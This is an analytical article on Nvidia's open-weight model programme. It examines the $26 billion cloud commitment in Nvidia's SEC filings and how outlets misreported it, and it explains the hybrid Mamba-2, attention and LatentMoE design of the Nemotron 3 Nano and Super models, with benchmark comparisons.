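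Two weeks after release, Nvidia's newest model, Nemotron 3 Super, had 19 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of its size had at the same age. This comparison may somewhat overstate Super's popularity, because Lambert and Brand combined downloads of the different number formats in which Nvidia published it, while their ranking appears to list some other models' formats separately.

### The ATOM Project and the case for Chinese models

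Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, launched the ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project in August 2025. The project's essay argues that the United States should fund open models of its own.

Its main argument is that academics and startups can't examine the internals of closed models, so they study open ones and build on whichever are best. Much of the 2025 research on reinforcement learning used Qwen. This gives the developer of a popular model influence and attention, and Lambert believes that the United States owes its lead in AI to the same kind of sharing, including Google's publication of the Transformer design. He thinks Llama 4's weakness was a symptom of Meta competing alone against at least five Chinese laboratories, since no single company could expect to win every time.

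In the essay, Lambert recommends at least one American laboratory, and preferably several, with 10,000 or more leading GPUs each. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048, but a laboratory also needs chips for experiments during the main run. Lambert argues that spreading the same chips over many small projects would not work because the best open models had 200 to 600 billion parameters or more. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, renting 10,000 GPUs for a year would cost about $175 million, which is very little for Nvidia but a lot for a university.

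The reply is that a free model benefits whoever uses it, wherever it comes from. A company that runs Qwen on its own machines sends no data to China. Hugging Face similarly argues that governments can adapt open models to local law and rely less on foreign cloud companies. Nvidia's own history supports this, since it trained Llama-Nemotron on R1's output. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later called models like Kimi "excellent" and said that they should be embraced rather than banned.

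This argument is convincing for models that are already out, but less so for future ones. Developers who depended on Llama had no say when Meta began to reconsider open releases, and Alibaba could do the same. The Decoder noted departures from the Qwen team in March 2026. Nvidia also worries, for commercial reasons, that Chinese developers might tune their models for rival chips.

Security is another objection to relying on Chinese models. Lambert mentions fears of backdoors and censored answers, and Tunguz cites a finding by NIST, the US standards agency, that Chinese models were 12 times as susceptible to attacks that hijack an agent. That finding is a good reason to check a particular model before using it, but a weaker reason to prefer American models in general, because most American models also come without their training data and outsiders can't fully check them either. Ai2's models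 are easier to check, but they are too small to replace DeepSeek's or Moonshot's.

The two positions are mostly compatible, since a startup can build on Qwen today while someone else pays for an American alternative. The main disagreement is over whether that alternative is worth the cost, which matters most to those who would pay for it.

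## November 2025: what the $26 billion in Nvidia's filing is

WIRED's report in March 2026 gave the impression that Nvidia had decided to pay for an American alternative itself. But the $26 billion in the filing behind the report is for rented cloud capacity, and that passage does not mention open models. Nvidia probably uses much of this capacity to develop open models, but its filings don't give the share.

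### The text of the note

On 19 November, Nvidia (2025) announced its results for the quarter that ended on 26 October. The $26 billion appears in Note 11 of its *Form 10-Q* (2025), the detailed quarterly report that companies listed in the United States file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The note covers commitments, which are promises to pay for things a company has ordered but not yet received. If Nvidia signs a contract to rent servers for four years at $1 billion a year, its commitments rise by $4 billion that day. A year later, $3 billion of that is left.

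Nvidia put its "multi-year cloud service agreement commitments" at $26 billion. Its fiscal years end in late January, with fiscal 2026 ending on 25 January 2026. It expected to pay $1 billion in the last quarter of fiscal 2026, $6 billion in each of fiscal 2027 and 2028, $5 billion in fiscal 2029, $4 billion in fiscal 2030, and $4 billion in fiscal 2031 or later.

Nvidia said it expected to use the agreements "to support our research and development efforts and DGX Cloud offerings". Besides language models, Nvidia's research and development covers chips, networking equipment and software for self-driving cars, all of which take computing power to develop.

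DGX Cloud is Nvidia's service for renting out computing power. The machines are in a cloud company's data centre, and the customer pays Nvidia to use them with Nvidia's software. For example, a drug company that needs 500 GPUs for three months could rent them from Nvidia, which would itself be renting them from a cloud company. Capacity used this way is unrelated to Nvidia's own models unless the customer runs one.

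The $26 billion could also fall. Nvidia said some capacity may be "reduced, terminated or sold to others by the CSPs" (cloud service providers), which would reduce its commitments. It did not say how much of the capacity was subject to such terms.

Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results*, a summary for investors, gives the same total and the same two purposes for the commitments, and adds that the total had been $12.6 billion three months earlier. Nvidia therefore signed at least $13.4 billion of new agreements, net of any cancellations, in one quarter. It did not explain the increase in either document.

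### WIRED's claim and the executives' confirmation

WIRED attributed its figure to a 2025 financial filing but did not say which line it used. It almost certainly used the cloud commitments. The amount and the year match, and five years is a fair approximation of the payment schedule. Nvidia was due to pay $22 billion by January 2030, a little over four years after the date of the accounts, and the other $4 billion in the following year or later.

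No other item in the note is close to $26 billion. Nvidia listed $50.3 billion of commitments for manufacturing and components, $6.5 billion for investments in other companies and $2.1 billion for everything else. The amount also suggests that the figure comes from this quarter, since the cloud commitments were less than half as large in July 2025 and had reached $27 billion by January 2026. The match is still an inference, because neither Nvidia nor WIRED appears to have published a clarification.

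The main evidence for WIRED's interpretation is that Nvidia executives, in The Decoder's words, "confirmed the plans". This deserves some weight, because executives know what the company intends to do with its rented machines, and the filing is too vague to rule out their account. But "the plans" is ambiguous. The executives may have confirmed that Nvidia was investing heavily in open models, which was obvious from its releases, or that open models were the main use of the cloud contracts. They may also have confirmed that the whole $26 billion was for open models, but that is hard to reconcile with the mention of DGX Cloud.

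Alternatively, Nvidia may have had an internal budget of about $26 billion for open models, separate from the cloud contracts. It would be an unlikely coincidence for the two amounts to match, and a separate budget would not explain why WIRED cited a filing.

Nvidia's open-model programme could cost more or less than WIRED's figure of $26 billion. The figure includes some rented computing capacity that has other uses, but it leaves out researchers' salaries and any work done on computers Nvidia owns.

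### The size of the sum

Spread evenly over five years, $26 billion is $5.2 billion a year. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for fiscal 2026, so the yearly sum is about 2.4% of revenue. The largest payments on the original schedule, in fiscal 2027 and 2028, were $6 billion each, or 2.8% of fiscal 2026 revenue. Nvidia spent much more, $40.4 billion, on buying back its own shares in fiscal 2026.

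The cloud payments are large relative to Nvidia's research budget. The company spent $18.5 billion on research and development in fiscal 2026, 43% more than the year before, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual report. An average year of cloud payments equals 28% of that spending, and a $6 billion year equals 32%.

These percentages compare future payments with past spending, and Nvidia's research spending is growing fast. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports $6.3 billion of research spending in the three months to April 2026. At that rate, Nvidia would spend about $25 billion in a year, and $6 billion in payments would be 24% of that. The comparison also assumes that all the payments count as research, but the cost of capacity that Nvidia passes on to DGX Cloud customers would normally count as a cost of sales.

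Computing is taking up a growing part of the research budget. The "compute and infrastructure" portion rose by 79% in fiscal 2026, while pay and benefits rose by 29%. Computing costs drove much of the budget's growth, but Nvidia gives only percentages for these increases, so readers can't tell how large those costs are or how much of the computing was for Nemotron.

At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, $6 billion a year would pay for the chips of 34 laboratories of the size Lambert recommends. The newest chips cost more than $2 an hour, so the true number is lower, but Nvidia could still supply several such laboratories with a fraction of the capacity it rents. WIRED's claim would matter for open models even if the figure were several times too high.

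### Later filings, January to November 2026

Nvidia has updated the figure every quarter. The table shows when it expected to make the payments, in billions of dollars.

| Date of accounts | Total | FY 2026 | FY 2027 | FY 2028 | FY 2029 | FY 2030 | FY 2031 | FY 2032 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Oct 2025 | 26 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4, including later years | – |
| 25 Jan 2026 | 27 | – | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
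| 26 Apr 2026 | 30 | – | 6 (rest of year) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 26 Jul 2026 | 29 | – | 3 (rest of year) | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Nvidia kept signing new contracts, although the total changed little. The schedules imply that it paid roughly $5 billion between October 2025 and July 2026. Without new agreements, the total would have fallen to about $21 billion, so Nvidia must have added around $8 billion. The growth is clearer in the payments due from fiscal 2028 onwards, which Nvidia expected to total $19 billion as of October 2025 and $26 billion as of July 2026.

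Nvidia's commitments to suppliers grew much faster than its cloud agreements, rising from $50.3 billion to $279 billion over the same nine months. Revenue also grew faster, so the cloud agreements fell from 46% of a quarter's revenue in October 2025 to 30% in July 2026.

The stated purpose of the agreements changed more than their total did. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia removed DGX Cloud from that purpose and mentioned only research and development. It also left DGX Cloud out of the description of its main business segment, which had included it in the October accounts. In the April accounts, Nvidia wrote that it would "primarily" use the agreements for research and development.

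Nvidia (2026) first linked the rented capacity to open models in its accounts for July 2026. It said the capacity serves its work on open models, such as Nemotron, Cosmos and GR00T, and on software for self-driving vehicles. Cosmos and GR00T are models for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. This is the closest Nvidia has come in a filing to endorsing WIRED's interpretation, and it makes that interpretation look much more plausible than the November 2025 text did.

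It doesn't settle the matter, though. Nvidia gave no split between the models and the driving software, and training software on video from cars can take a lot of computing. It also didn't say how much of the open-model work was on Nemotron. The July 2026 description may not apply to the contracts of October 2025, because Nvidia seems to have changed how it sorts its agreements since then.

The evidence for this is a separate category of "AI cloud agreements" in the July accounts, worth $36 billion. Under these, a company that specialises in renting out AI computing buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia promises to rent capacity from it. If the cloud company sells the capacity to someone else at a better price, Nvidia owes less. The arrangement works partly as a guarantee, since the cloud company knows it has at least one customer when it buys the chips.

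Nvidia mentioned resale by the providers when it described its ordinary cloud agreements in October 2025 and January 2026, but had removed the reference by April. The original $26 billion may therefore have included some such guarantees, which Nvidia would have had to pay for only if nobody else wanted the capacity. If so, less than the full $26 billion was meant for Nvidia's own research. But Nvidia also said it might use capacity from the new category for research, so the $29 billion may understate what is available to its researchers.

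When Nvidia reported its July results, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that the cloud agreements and the company's data-centre leases together supported research ranging from chip design to open models, as quoted by Peddie in *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*. Nvidia is more specific in its accounts, where it assigns the leases mainly to the design and testing of chips, networking products and systems, and the cloud agreements to models and driving software.

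Coverage of the next quarter's results focused on larger sums. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported in November that Nvidia's commitments had risen to $390 billion. The comparable total in July was probably $366 billion, and the cloud agreements made up about 8% of it. It is unclear from the new total whether those agreements had grown since.

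None of the four filings in the table lists spending on models separately. Nvidia reports research and development as a single line, and its cloud commitments are the closest thing to a published figure for the computing behind Nemotron. For July 2026, one can safely conclude only that open models and driving software together accounted for most or all of a $29 billion commitment. For October 2025, it is uncertain whether they accounted for most of the commitment.

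### Errors in other accounts of the figure

Other outlets often made the claim more definite when they repeated WIRED's story. Keegan, in *Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion training its own open-weight AI models*, correctly cited a 2025 filing but wrote that the money was "to train" the models. Nvidia also needs research computing to generate synthetic data, test models and try out new designs, and in November 2025 the total still included capacity for DGX Cloud customers.

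Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia confirms building AI models that compete with its own biggest customers* called the $26 billion "earmarked" for Nvidia's own models. That word means set aside for a single purpose, but Nvidia had named two broad purposes and warned that the total could shrink. The article also gave the period as four years in one place and five in another.

The filing was already almost four months old in March 2026, when, according to *NVIDIA Invests $26 Billion in Open-Weight AI Models*, SEC filings revealed the plan. By then Nvidia had reported a newer figure of $27 billion. The article also describes the sum as a sign that Nvidia was turning from a chip maker into a model developer, but Nvidia had been publishing language models since 2023, and payments equal to 2 or 3% of its revenue do not amount to a change of business.

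*Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* is better on the source of the figure, because it identifies the cloud agreements and quotes their stated purpose. But it claims that the commitment "dwarfs" what most AI laboratories spend on computing, and compares the total, which is spread over more than five years, with the $14 billion that OpenAI was reportedly burning through in 2026 alone. The January schedule put Nvidia's payments for fiscal 2027, which covers most of 2026, at about $7 billion, half of OpenAI's figure. Cash burn is also a poor measure of spending on computing because it is net of a company's income, so OpenAI's computing bill could have been considerably higher.

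## December 2025: the Nemotron 3 family and its hybrid design

On 15 December 2025, about four weeks after the results that contained the $26 billion note, Nvidia (2025) announced the three Nemotron 3 models. Nano, with about 30 billion parameters and 3 billion active, came out that day. Nvidia promised Super (about 100 billion, with 10 billion active) and Ultra (about 500 billion, with 50 billion active) for the first half of 2026. Super later grew to about 120 billion and Ultra to 550 billion, according to reference notes by Lockwood.

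The models keep the hybrid design of Nemotron-H, with many Mamba-2 layers and a few attention layers, and add a mixture of experts. Nvidia's announcement said the whole family uses a "latent" mixture of experts, but according to the company's white paper, only Super and Ultra do. Those two are also the only models with multi-token prediction and training in the NVFP4 number format. Nano therefore best shows what the hybrid design does without these additions.

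### What attention costs on long tasks

An attention layer turns each token into three short lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. For a new token, the layer compares the query with the key of every token so far, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A high score means that the earlier token is relevant. The output is an average of all the values, in which token *i* has the weight

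exp(*s*<sub>i</sub>) / (exp(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + exp(*s*<sub>2</sub>) + … + exp(*s*<sub>t</sub>))

where *s*<sub>i</sub> is the token's score, divided by a constant, and *t* is the number of tokens so far. The exponentials exaggerate differences between scores. If three tokens score 6, 1 and 1, the first gets 98.7% of the weight. This is how a Transformer can copy one phone number out of a long list almost exactly.

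Attention takes a lot of computation, though. The 50,000th token requires 50,000 comparisons in every head of every attention layer, and doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the total.

Memory is the other cost. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the server stores them in the attention cache instead of calculating them again each time. Bae, Acun and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, a study from Meta, give the size of the cache for one layer. For a whole model it is

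cache in bytes = 2 × attention layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. Each layer stores one key and one value per token for each key-value head, and the head size is the number of entries in each key or value.

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Transformer for *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024). It has 32 attention layers, each with 32 heads of size 128, so its cache takes up 524,288 bytes per token at 2 bytes per number. An agent with a history of 50,000 tokens would need 26 gigabytes of cache, more than the 17 gigabytes for the model's parameters. Each agent running at the same time needs its own cache, and the chip has to read all of it to produce each new token.

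### How a Mamba-2 layer works

The fixed-size summary in a Mamba-2 layer is a table of numbers called the state. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, introduced the design. For each new token, the layer calculates four things:

- the content to store, *x*
- an address to write it to, *B*
- an address to read from, *C*
- a retention factor, *a*, between 0 and 1

It then updates the state, *h*, and reads from it:

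1. **Update:** *h*<sub>t</sub> = *a*<sub>t</sub> *h*<sub>t−1</sub> + *B*<sub>t</sub> *x*<sub>t</sub>
2. **Read-out:** *y*<sub>t</sub> = *C*<sub>t</sub> · *h*<sub>t</sub>

The first equation shrinks the old state a little and adds the new content, and the second produces the layer's output. Neither requires going back over the text, so the millionth token takes no more computation than the tenth.

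A very small state can return the wrong values. Suppose it has only two numbers, *a* is always 1, and the layer has to remember 5 for Ana, 8 for Ben and 10 for Cal. The layer writes Ana's 5 at the address (1, 0) and Ben's 8 at (0, 1), so the state is (5, 8). Reading at Ana's address correctly gives 1 × 5 + 0 × 8 = 5. But two numbers have room for only two independent addresses, so Cal's has to overlap with the others. If Cal's address is (0.6, 0.8), writing 10 there adds (6, 8) and the state becomes (11, 16). Reading at Ana's address now gives 11 instead of 5, and reading at Cal's gives 19.4 instead of 10.

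A retention factor below 1 makes room for new content by fading the old. At a constant 0.99, 37% of an item is left after 100 tokens and almost nothing after 1,000. The layer calculates a new factor for each token, so it can keep its state through an irrelevant passage and clear it when the subject changes. It has to do this before processing the later text that determines what is needed, whereas an attention layer still has all the earlier content at that point.

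Dao and Gu show that the two kinds of layer are similar. An earlier token's content contributes to the output in proportion to the match between *C* and that token's *B*, multiplied by all the retention factors since. *C* therefore acts like a query, *B* like a key and *x* like a value. The main thing missing is the exponential step that lets attention single out the best match and ignore near misses.

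Real states are much larger than two numbers. In Nano, the state of each Mamba-2 layer has 64 heads with 128 × 64 numbers each, or 524,288 in total. Lockwood says Super's state uses 32 bits per number because rounding errors compound. At that precision, the state of one Nano layer takes 2.1 megabytes. One of Nano's attention layers needs the same amount of memory for a text of 2,048 tokens, and less for shorter texts. At a million tokens, the attention layer needs about a gigabyte, while the Mamba-2 layer still needs 2.1 megabytes.

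Mamba-2 simplified the earlier Mamba design by using one retention factor per head, which suits the matrix-multiplication circuits on GPUs. Dao and Gu found that this made the core calculation 2 to 8 times as fast as Mamba's. It became faster than a highly optimised version of attention on sequences of about 2,000 tokens, and was 6 times as fast at 16,000.

### Why a few attention layers remain

Waleffe and colleagues tested what information a fixed-size state loses by giving their models a phone book and asking for one person's number. The Transformer was right nearly every time up to 4,096 tokens, the length it was trained on. A model with only Mamba-2 layers, trained on the same data, started making mistakes at about 500 tokens. Its wrong answers often had several correct digits in the right places, which the researchers call "fuzzy memory". Naming the person before showing the phone book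 helped but did not eliminate the errors.

After 1.1 trillion tokens of training, the pure Mamba-2 model also did badly on MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions. It scored 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the Transformer scored 46%. But when the researchers removed the lettered options and measured the probability each model assigned to the text of each answer, the two were about level. The Mamba-2 model had apparently learned the same facts but had trouble linking an answer to its letter, which also requires looking something up in the text. With 3.5 trillion tokens of training, the gap on the lettered version shrank to 1.4 points, but the phone-book problem remained.

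Adding a few attention layers fixed both problems. The team's hybrid, with 4 attention layers out of 56, beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points. After further training on long texts, it could look up numbers perfectly in a phone book of more than 150,000 tokens, but it struggled with three tests of answering questions from several documents at once.

Dao and Gu suggest that the Mamba-2 layers do the general processing and the attention layers handle retrieval, so the state doesn't have to hold every detail. In their experiments with a small 48-layer model, the first attention layer brought the largest improvement, and results were best with about 10% attention. More attention made the model worse and slower. Waleffe and colleagues arrived at about 8%. Dao and Gu also co-authored that study, which Nvidia led, so the two findings are not independent.

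### The layers and training of Nemotron 3 Nano

Nano has 52 layers: 23 Mamba-2 layers, 23 expert layers and 6 attention layers. Mamba-2 and expert layers mostly alternate, with an attention layer inserted at intervals. In each expert layer, a router sends each token to 6 of 128 experts, and 2 more experts process every token. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives the model's size as 31.6 billion parameters, with 3.2 billion active.

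By the formula above, Nano's attention cache takes 6,144 bytes per token at 16 bits per number, or 0.3 gigabytes for a 50,000-token history. That is 1/85 of what the 8-billion-parameter Transformer needs. Mamba-2 accounts for only part of the reduction. Having 6 attention layers instead of 32 shrinks the cache by a factor of 5.3, and storing 2 sets of keys and values per layer instead of 32 shrinks it by another factor of 16. Many ordinary Transformers also share keys and values between heads.

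Nano has only six attention layers, and they were the most sensitive to rounding when Nvidia compressed the model from 16 to 8 bits per number. Nvidia therefore left them at 16 bits, along with the six Mamba-2 layers that feed into them. The compressed model kept about 99% of the original's accuracy on a typical test.

Nvidia also left out position codes, which most Transformers need because attention scores alone don't depend on word order. Mamba-2 layers process tokens in order, so they already pass on information about word order. The usual codes tend to fail on texts longer than those in training, and Nvidia wanted Nano to handle up to a million tokens.

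Pretraining used 25 trillion tokens, first 23.5 trillion from a varied mixture and then 1.5 trillion of higher quality. Most of the text was in sequences of 8,192 tokens. Nvidia added 121 billion tokens of long-text training, with sequences of up to about 512,000 tokens. It included short sequences in this training after finding that using only long ones slightly lowered scores on ordinary tests.

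For fine-tuning, Nvidia used more than 18 million examples, many of them generated by Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss models. It found that some of these models occasionally produced reasoning that promoted nationalistic narratives, so it removed examples containing phrases such as "our nation" or "our party". Subtler slants could have survived this keyword filter. In reinforcement learning, Nvidia trained on maths, coding, tool use and other tasks at the same time, because training on one kind of task alone often permanently worsened performance on the others.

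### How Nano compared with Qwen3 and gpt-oss

Nvidia compared Nano with two open models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. With 8,000 tokens of input and 16,000 of output on a single H200 chip, Nano's throughput was 3.3 times that of Qwen3 and 2.2 times that of gpt-oss. Qwen3 has about as many total and active parameters as Nano, so most of the difference between them probably comes from Nano's smaller cache. Nvidia expects Nano's advantage to grow with longer texts.

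| Test | What it measures | Nano | Qwen3 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 78.3 | 80.9 | 75.0 |
| AIME 2025, without tools | Competition maths | 89.1 | 85.0 | 91.7 |
| GPQA, without tools | Graduate-level science | 73.0 | 73.4 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 68.3 | 66.0 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Bench | Fixing real software bugs | 38.8 | 22.0 | 34.0 |
| Terminal Bench, hard tasks | Command-line work | 8.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
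| TauBench V2 | Customer service with tools | 49.0 | 47.7 | 47.5 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 71.5 | 51.0 | 65.0 |
| RULER, 1 million tokens | Mainly finding facts in long texts | 86.3 | 77.5 | – |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 35.9 | 59.0 | 34.0 |
| MMLU-ProX | Knowledge in many languages | 59.5 | 77.6 | 69.1 |

Nvidia writes that Nano surpassed both rivals "in all categories", but its own scores contradict this. Nano was clearly ahead in following instructions and fixing software, about even in science and customer service, and far behind on MMLU-ProX. Nvidia took the rivals' scores from their developers or from Artificial Analysis where it could and ran the other tests itself, so test conditions may have differed.

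The long-text results are the most relevant to the hybrid design, and they are mixed. Nano beat Qwen3 by 9 points on RULER at a million tokens but lost to it by 23 points on AA-LCR. It seems good at finding a fact in a long text and much worse at working out what several documents imply together. Training could also explain the weakness, since Nvidia used long documents of at most 32,000 tokens in reinforcement learning.

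In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) ran their own tests on Nano's base model, the version before post-training. It scored 77.1 on the programming test HumanEval, close to the 78.1 Nvidia reported, but 4.6 on the maths test MATH, where Nvidia reported 82.9. A gap that large almost certainly comes from how the two teams prompted the model or extracted its answers, especially since Nano scored 86.3 on school maths problems in the same set of tests.

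### Evidence from other laboratories

Merrill and colleagues, mostly at Ai2, also made one of the best comparisons of a hybrid with an ordinary Transformer. They retrained Ai2's 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with three quarters of its attention layers replaced and nearly everything else unchanged. The hybrid reached the same MMLU score with 49% fewer training tokens. On RULER with 64,000 tokens, it scored 76.9 against the original's 70.9, and 85.0 when the team also removed the position codes. The replaced layers had used sliding-window attention, which covers only the latest 4,096 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that a hybrid beats a model with full attention in every layer.

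It also doesn't fully support Nvidia's choice of Mamba-2. The new layers were Gated DeltaNet, a rival type that clears what the state holds at an address before writing there. In the phone-number example, reading the state after storing Cal's 10 would give 5.36 for Ana, 8.48 for Ben and exactly 10 for Cal. In Ai2's smaller experiments, Gated DeltaNet hybrids did better than Mamba-2 hybrids at every size. The Mamba-2 hybrid beat the Transformer at most sizes but fell behind at the largest, a billion parameters. That single reversal, among small models that weren't exactly equal in size, is a reason to doubt Nvidia's choice but doesn't refute it.

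Bae and colleagues found that, with equal training data, a billion-parameter hybrid with 2 attention layers and 11 Mamba-2 layers averaged 53.3% on standard tests, against 52.0% for a Transformer, and used a sixth of the cache. An even split between the two layer types gave the best quality, but the researchers recommend about one attention layer to five Mamba-2 layers to balance quality and speed. Nano's ratio is about one to four. The researchers also warn against putting attention first, and Nano starts with Mamba-2.

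Their recall test hid a seven-digit number in texts of up to 14,000 tokens, although the models had trained on 8,000. The Transformer failed almost completely beyond its training length, the pure Mamba-2 model missed distant numbers, and hybrids remained reliable up to about 1.5 times the training length. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) reports a different ranking for models that write text in blocks. At twice the training length of 1,024 tokens, the attention model found 12% of the hidden items, the hybrid 53% and the Mamba model 76%. All three had been nearly perfect within the training length, and the paper attributes the attention model's collapse to unfamiliar position codes. Nemotron 3's attention layers don't use position codes, so they should be less prone to this failure.

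Other developers have also adopted hybrid designs. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi Linear use forms of DeltaNet, while IBM's Granite 4.0 uses Mamba.

MiniMax, by contrast, dropped its hybrid design. Its earlier MiniMax-Text-01 combined full attention with Lightning Attention, which needs less compute, but all 62 layers of its M2 model use full attention, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*. LMSYS (2025) recounted in November that small hybrids had matched full attention on standard tests. But according to MiniMax's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, "clear deficits" appeared at a larger scale in multi-hop reasoning, where a model must find one fact to know which to look for next, such as finding the city where a company is based and then that city's mayor.

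MiniMax also objected on practical grounds that the more efficient designs lacked built-in support for reusing the processed beginning of a text, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*. This matters for agents, which resend their history at every step. The article also reports that scores on a RULER word-extraction task at 128,000 tokens fell from 90.0 to 72.0 with sliding-window attention. This is weak evidence against Mamba-2 because a sliding window excludes distant text altogether.

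The multi-hop objection is harder to dismiss because it matches Nano's results. Nano did well on RULER, where most tasks involve finding or counting things, and badly on AA-LCR, which requires reasoning. Qwen3, the only one of the three models Nvidia compared that has full attention in every layer, scored 59.0 on AA-LCR. Gpt-oss, which restricts some of its attention layers to a short window, did as poorly as Nano. This could easily be a coincidence, because the three models were trained so differently. Neither Ai2's nor Meta's experiments tested multi-hop reasoning in a hybrid anywhere near the size of MiniMax's models.

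## March 2026: the architecture of Nemotron 3 Super

Nemotron 3 Super came out three months after Nano. It has the same three kinds of layer and nearly four times as many parameters. Unlike Nano, it compresses each token before the experts process it, and it can draft several tokens ahead and then check them together.

### Layers and parameter count

The model has 88 layers: 40 Mamba-2 layers, 40 expert layers and 8 attention layers. The Mamba-2 layers, which keep a fixed-size summary of the text, alternate with the expert layers. The first attention layer is the eighth layer, and the others follow at intervals of 9 or 11. Attention makes up 9% of the layers, within the 8 to 10% range that worked best in the earlier experiments with hybrids.

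Between layers, the model represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, a length called the model's width. Each expert layer has 512 small experts, from which the router picks 22 per token, and one larger shared expert that processes every token. The model accepts texts of up to a million tokens.

*Nemotron 3 Super* gives nearly all the numbers needed to check its count of 120.6 billion parameters against the 128 billion that The Decoder repeated from WIRED. For example, each small expert has two tables of 1,024 × 2,688 parameters, or 5.5 million in total, and there are 512 × 40 such experts. The paper omits only the vocabulary size. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which describes a version of Super adapted for Welsh and British users, gives it as 131,000 tokens.

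| Part of the model | Parameters (billions) | Used for each token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Small experts | 112.7 | 4.8 |
| Shared experts | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Compression and routing | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mamba-2 layers | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Attention layers | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Tables that convert tokens to and from numbers | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Total | 120.7 | 12.8 |

The sums are within 0.1 billion of Nvidia's figures of 120.6 billion parameters in total and 12.7 billion active. WIRED's figure of 128 billion is probably a mistake, unless it includes something outside the main model. The small experts hold 93% of all the parameters but only 38% of those used for a given token. The Mamba-2 layers hold almost as many of the parameters used for each token.

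### LatentMoE: smaller experts, and more of them

In a mixture of experts, moving data often takes longer than computing. Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *LatentMoE*, express the cost of moving data in terms of three quantities: the width *d* of the token that enters an expert, the expert's inner width *m*, and the number of experts per token, *K*. For experts like Super's, their analysis gives

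parameters to load for each expert = 2 × *d* × *m*

bytes to move between chips for each token = 2.5 × *K* × *d*

The 2 is there because each expert has two tables. The 2.5 comes from assuming that each number travels to the expert in 4 bits, or half a byte, and that the result comes back in 16 bits, or two bytes. The main bottleneck is loading parameters when there are few users and moving tokens when there are many.

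Only *d* appears in both formulas, so reducing it lowers both costs. Reducing *m* or *K* would lower only one, and Elango and colleagues argue that it would also make the model worse. What an expert layer can compute depends on *K* × *m*, the number of inner units that work on each token.

LatentMoE therefore reduces *d* from 4,096 to 1,024. An expert layer in Super handles a token in four steps.

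1. **Project down.** The layer multiplies the token's 4,096 numbers by a table of trained parameters to get a list of 1,024.
2. **Route.** The router scores all 512 experts and picks 22. It reads the original 4,096 numbers, so compression can't make its choices worse. (Nvidia's launch announcement puts compression before routing, but the formulas in *LatentMoE* are clear on this point.)
3. **Compute.** Each chosen expert expands the 1,024 numbers to 2,688, sets the negative ones to zero, squares the rest, and reduces the result to 1,024 numbers again.
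4. **Project up.** The layer takes a weighted sum of the 22 results and multiplies it by another table to get back to 4,096 numbers.

The shared expert works on the uncompressed token, and the layer adds its result at the end. In symbols, for a token *x*,

output = *W*<sub>up</sub> · Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> *E*<sub>i</sub>(*W*<sub>down</sub> · *x*) + *S*(*x*)

where the sum runs over the 22 chosen experts *E*<sub>i</sub>, *p*<sub>i</sub> is the router's weight for each, and *S* is the shared expert.

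Compressing the token fourfold makes each expert a quarter as large, so the same memory holds four times as many experts. The table compares one of Super's layers with an ordinary mixture-of-experts layer of the same width.

| For one layer | Ordinary experts | LatentMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 128 | 512 |
| Experts per token | 6 | 22 |
| Parameters per expert | 22.0 million | 5.5 million |
| Parameters in all the experts | 2.8 billion | 2.8 billion |
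| Expert parameters used per token | 132 million | 121 million |
| Data moved per token | 61 kilobytes | 56 kilobytes |
| Inner units per token | 16,128 | 59,136 |

The main benefit, shown in the last row, is that each token gets 3.7 times as many inner units while the model loads and moves slightly less data. The router can also choose from about 10<sup>38</sup> combinations instead of 5 billion, though a model doesn't need most of them.

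Four times 6 is 24, but Nvidia chose 22 experts and doesn't explain why. The likely reason is that the two projections and the larger router add about 10 million parameters per token, and dropping two experts saves 11 million.

Elango and colleagues illustrate the two delays with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B running on 64 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. They calculate that each expert would need about 1,400 tokens at once before arithmetic took longer than loading, while a service that has to respond quickly typically has a few hundred. For a busy service, they estimate that moving tokens takes nine times as long as the arithmetic. Both figures look too high. For the first, they count a full byte for each 4-bit number, and correcting that lowers the figure to about 430 tokens. For the second, they count only one of the three tables in a Qwen3 expert, so the ratio is nearer three. Moving data still takes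 longer than arithmetic in both situations, but by a smaller margin than they estimate.

### How well LatentMoE works

Too much compression loses information. Elango and colleagues trained 16-billion-parameter models at several compression ratios and found that quality was maintained at ratios up to 4, provided that the number of experts increased proportionally. Compressing by 4 without adding experts made the model clearly worse.

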